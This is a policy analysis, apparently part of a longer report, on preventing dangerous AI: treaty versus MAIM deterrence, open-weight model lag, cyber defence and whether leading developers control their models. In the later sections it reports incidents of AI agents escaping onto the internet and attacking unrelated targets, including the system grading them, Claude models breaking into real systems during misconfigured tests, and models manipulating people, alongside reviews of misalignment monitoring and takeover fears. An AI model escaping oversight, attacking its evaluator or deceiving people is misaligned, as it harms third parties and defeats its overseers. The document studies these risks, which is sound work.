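Both schemes try to stop a project before anyone has built a dangerous system, because threats may not work afterwards. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), an AI that has escaped human control and can copy itself may be immune to sanctions, lawsuits and possibly even force. It would have no capital city to protect, and might not care about punishment.

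The schemes therefore depend on early warning and on a line that governments agree about, but they draw the line in different places.

| | Draft agreement | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When others should act | When somebody exceeds the limits on training, chips or research | When AI systems start doing AI research by themselves, or at another point that rivals choose |
| Who keeps watch | Inspectors and spies | Mainly spies at first |
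| What developers may do in the meantime | Run existing models and train small new ones | Anything their rivals will tolerate |
| More likely mistake | Stopping harmless work | Acting too late |

The draft's line is better for preventing accidents. A limit on chips applies long before anyone has a system that could escape, and it doesn't require a foreign government to judge what a model can do. Under MAIM, several countries could keep improving their systems until they were close to automated research, and any of them could misjudge how close it was. Sabotage might also make an accident more likely, because a developer that has lost six months to an attack may skip safety tests to make up the time.

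But MAIM could start without a treaty, and a threat of sabotage might make a reckless government more careful. The two ideas could also be combined, since the draft needs a threat of force to deal with states that refuse it, and MAIM needs inspections to avoid attacking the wrong target. Abecassis suggests that rivals act earlier, when advanced chips are manufactured or concentrated in data centres, which is close to the draft's approach. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to reach agreements that states can verify and enforce.

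### War and false alarms

A false alarm could be disastrous. Arnold imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is about to build superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. Fear of such an attack could also make each side want to strike first.

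A rough calculation shows how much the case for an attack depends on the reliability of the warning. Suppose a real superintelligence project has a 50 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, and a nuclear war would be as bad as the catastrophe. If the alarm is certainly real, an attack lowers the total risk as long as its chance of starting a nuclear war is below about 33 per cent. If the alarm has only a 15 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example of inspectors visiting 100 sites, that threshold falls to about 4 per cent.

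Reliable inspections would therefore make it easier to justify force against a real project, and would prevent some attacks on suspected projects that did not exist. On these figures, enforcing the ban against a small country is also less dangerous than enforcing it against China or the United States. An attack on a state without nuclear weapons might kill many people, but it would be much less likely to end in a nuclear war.

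Taiwan makes the danger worse because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race could turn a crisis there into a war. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would accept inspections without formally joining the agreement they propose, as it already does with its nuclear plants.

Force and sanctions would also become less useful over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The coalition could then no longer prevent this by bombing large data centres or withholding rare chips. It would have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and think would be wrong.

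## Whether the first builder of advanced AI could stop others' misuse

As force and sanctions become less useful, it may seem better for a careful developer to build advanced AI first and use it to protect everyone else. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A careful developer can get ahead of the careless ones.
2. Its lead will last long enough to be useful.
3. The lead will let it stop others from misusing AI, or protect people when they do.
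4. It will keep control of its own system.

The argument holds only if all four are true. If each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent.

### From building first to slowing down

Aschenbrenner's 2024 plan for an American lead was an early version of this argument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published another that October in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a lead by building AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to become militarily superior and would offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

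Early in 2025, Amodei suggested that such a lead might last because AI systems would help make better AI systems, so a temporary lead might become "a durable advantage". Murrell (2025) quotes this passage in *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* and points out that Amodei wrote only that this might happen.

By September 2026 Amodei was more worried about going too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on developers to slow down, partly because AI has been doing more of the work of building its successors since about the summer. Amodei also cites the escape of OpenAI's agents onto the internet that July. By his account, they attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the system grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

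Amodei still opposes a pause and still thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that Anthropic is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices. When somebody joins Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that the other companies almost always take more interest after a few such messages.

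This method could plausibly influence companies that compete for the same engineers. It gives Anthropic no influence over a foreign military laboratory or a criminal, because neither is trying to recruit its staff. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Anthropic's success suggests that a company that presents itself as careful can get ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Anthropic is winning the AI race, and asks why anyone should trust the industry to police itself. The leader may not be careful enough. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much.

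### How long the lead lasts

Open-weight models provide the best public evidence of how quickly others catch up. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so anyone with enough chips can run the models, whereas closed models stay on their developers' computers.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day when a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

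Researchers have measured the gap in hacking skills in a similar way. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored as well on an index of cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used the institute's own tests and found a slightly smaller gap.

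| Who measured it | When | Skills tested | How far behind open-weight models were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI | Most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

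The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the secret tests probably better show how it handles new problems.

Unreleased models could make the real lead longer. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. If a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the company has had a six-month lead. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models.

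But the followers also have unreleased models. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot's paying customers could use the model from 23 October, twelve days before the weights came out. 23 October was only 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1, and Moonshot must already have had its model for some time. Secrecy therefore adds more to the leader's advantage over people who wait for a download than to its advantage over rival developers.

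A lead of three to ten months is short compared with the four-year American nuclear monopoly, which was not long enough to stop the Soviet bomb. A short lead might matter more in AI if Amodei is right that being ahead helps a developer get further ahead. The followers should then be falling further behind, and the table shows no clear sign of that. If AI is improving faster than before, however, a four-month gap represents more progress than it used to, so the leader may be pulling away in ability even though the gap in time has not changed.

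The gap between American and Chinese models is surprisingly small given how much more computing power American companies have. In a 2026 policy paper, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of leading models and wants democracies to protect their advantage in it. The Decoder reports the paper's estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would have 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories keep up by smuggling chips, renting American chips in foreign data centres and training their models on American models' answers.

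Stricter export controls might therefore lengthen the lead. Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that access to chips and chip-making tools was the most important thing the United States could control. The United States could keep these controls even if its own companies stopped building better models.

### What a company can forbid

A company with a closed model can do much to limit misuse by its own customers. Their requests go through its computers, so it can refuse to answer, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. It can also refuse whole groups of customers. In September 2025 Anthropic, which already barred users in China, extended the ban to companies anywhere with majority owners based there.

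In a staged release, a company gives a new model first to a few trusted customers, such as security teams, who can use it to repair software before criminals get anything similar. Licence terms are the weakest measure. They forbid certain uses, and the company can cancel the licence or sue if it finds out that someone has broken them.

None of this affects a developer that has trained its own model, because that developer was never a customer. If Anthropic closed every suspicious account, it would not change what Moonshot or a government laboratory could build. It also does not affect someone who runs a downloaded model, since their questions never leave their own computers. The model's developer can attach a licence that forbids attacks, but it cannot see whether anyone is obeying it, and the licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

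A downloaded model may also come with few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in SaferAI's tests, which involved cyberattacks or biology that could help someone make a weapon. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also strip the safeguards from open-weight models.

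The developer of an open-weight model can still make it less dangerous before publishing it. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot measured how well its model could write working attacks on software and deliberately made it worse at this. It is encouraging that a Chinese company did so though no agreement required it, but the leading American companies could not have made that decision for Moonshot.

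Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that it hardly matters any more who can use Anthropic's Mythos models, which are very good at hacking. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just told organisations to prepare for attackers with powerful AI. That advice was sound, but "moot" is an overstatement. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from most criminals for about that long. Whether the delay helps depends on what defenders do in that time.

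### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the time to repair software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many other programs use.

Programmers often test a library by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes, but even if a billion inputs cause no crash, the next one might. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input up to a certain size. People have written such proofs for decades, but verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took them about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs. A much simpler program checked each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. Claude sometimes had to repair a bug first,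 and some of these bugs had escaped notice for years.

Proving that software has no flaws of a certain type is better for defenders than ordinary bug-hunting, because a proof also rules out flaws that nobody has found. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more bug-hunting by both sides can help the attacker at first.

The proofs are still fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a simplified model of a computer with a RISC-V chip. Most servers use other chips. A program that never crashes may still have a badly designed login page that lets in the wrong people.

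Most software has no such proof, so its users depend on somebody finding flaws and everyone installing the repairs. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before sites were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but SC Media UK reported no mass attacks.

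This was a modest success for the defenders, who found the flaws first, and most sites seem to have escaped harm in those first days. But attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the open-weight model, could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

The number of servers exposed to an attack depends heavily on how fast the attackers work. Suppose that every two days, half of the servers that are still vulnerable install a fix. If attackers need ten days to work out an attack, about 3 per cent of the servers are still vulnerable when they strike, compared with about 71 per cent if they need one day. AI that finds more flaws for defenders to fix will therefore help much less if the fixes take weeks to reach people.

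A leading developer does gain some power to prevent misuse here, because its model can find flaws that attackers' models can't yet find. Defenders don't have to own that model. The researchers who found the PHP flaws used other companies' models, and a country without a leading developer could do the same if those companies were willing to sell to it.

### Pathogens and escaped AI

Software is unusually easy to defend. A fix can reach millions of computers in a day and costs almost nothing to copy, and an owner can often restore a damaged machine from a backup. Protecting people from a germ is much slower. Companies designed vaccines against Covid-19 within weeks of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first one to complete a large trial did not reach the public until December. Better AI might have shortened those weeks of design, but it would have done less to speed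 up trials and manufacturing or to persuade people who refused the injection.

A six-month lead therefore helps less against a pathogen. If an open-weight model could help somebody make a new one, a leading company might design a treatment before the attack and still be unable to deliver it in time. Defences such as better ventilation and stocks of good masks would help against many pathogens, but governments could buy these today without advanced AI.

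Cyber defence is more useful against an AI that has escaped control, because the AI would need computers to run on. If fewer computers had flaws, the AI could spread to fewer of them, and the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears would be harder. However, proofs about code don't stop an AI from deceiving people, and Benton notes that Anthropic's own models have manipulated people on the internet.

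Defense is harder if the escaped system is the best one in the world. A company that leads by six months would have to defend against it with older, weaker models. Copies of the same model might be strong enough, but they might also share the fault that made the first one dangerous. A lead protects people when criminals have older models, but in this case it would make people harder to protect.

### Whether the leader controls its own system

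In August 2026 Anthropic published an argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems, responded with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training methods.

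They were much less impressed by the evidence. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. That makes the reviewers' criticisms more credible, though we can't tell from them how safe the models were.

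Anthropic's own claims are also cautious in places. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes a severe hidden misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely", but Anthropic considers itself only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did have one. The company also acknowledges that its models may have hidden abilities, change suddenly as they get larger, and recognise tests more often than it believes.

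METR's reasoning is a serious problem for the plan to build advanced AI first. A developer needs a very capable system to restrain everyone else, but the best evidence that Anthropic's models were safe in July was that they were not very capable. Each improvement that makes a system more useful for stopping others therefore weakens the reason to think its developer can control it. Better safeguards could provide another reason, but the reviewers did not find that Anthropic's safeguards had done so yet.

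A developer also has to notice when it is approaching the danger. In November, METR published a second review about AI systems that speed up AI research, this time with access to a lot of private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

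Ordinary supervision also lapsed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic found three of the cases in July after searching about 141,000 records, but missed the fourth, which dated from January and came to light in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

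Claude's instructions make these incidents less alarming than the escape of OpenAI's agents, and the wider search counts in Anthropic's favour. Still, Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, took seven months to learn that its model had broken into somebody's computers. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is more generous. He sees the company as a good bet if the problems are hard but its methods can solve them. If the problems are far harder than those methods can handle, he expects things to go badly for everyone.

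### Whether defenders need the best models anyway

A government could accept all these doubts and still refuse to stop building advanced AI, arguing that its defenders need the best AI whatever anyone else does. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Anthropic thinks the standard defences against hackers are no longer enough.

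If only the United States froze its models at today's level, current trends suggest that open-weight models would match them within about three to seven months and then overtake them. American hospitals and banks would then face attackers with better tools than their own. On this view, building advanced AI can be worthwhile as a defense, much like developing vaccines, even if the builder can't stop others from misusing the technology.

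This is a good objection to a ban that one country adopts alone. It is much weaker against a ban that other developers also obey, because the attackers' tools would then stop improving too. Existing open-weight models would still be available, but defenders could use today's closed models against them.

Even against a one-country ban, the objection does not fully justify the plan to build first, because defenders need tools only somewhat better than those attackers have, not a superintelligence. Defenders can also download any model that attackers can, although they would get it on the same day and lose their head start. Part of the threat comes from the leading developers. If Chinese developers learn from American models, as Anthropic complains, they would probably improve more slowly without new American models. A government would have to weigh all of this against the risk from its own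 developers.

A short lead also leaves little room for caution. Amodei thinks an extra year or two to work on safety, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger. A developer three months ahead can stop for only about three months before somebody catches up, though unreleased models might extend that to six. To gain a year without losing its lead, it would need its rivals to slow down as well. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while continuing to restrict China's supply of chips.
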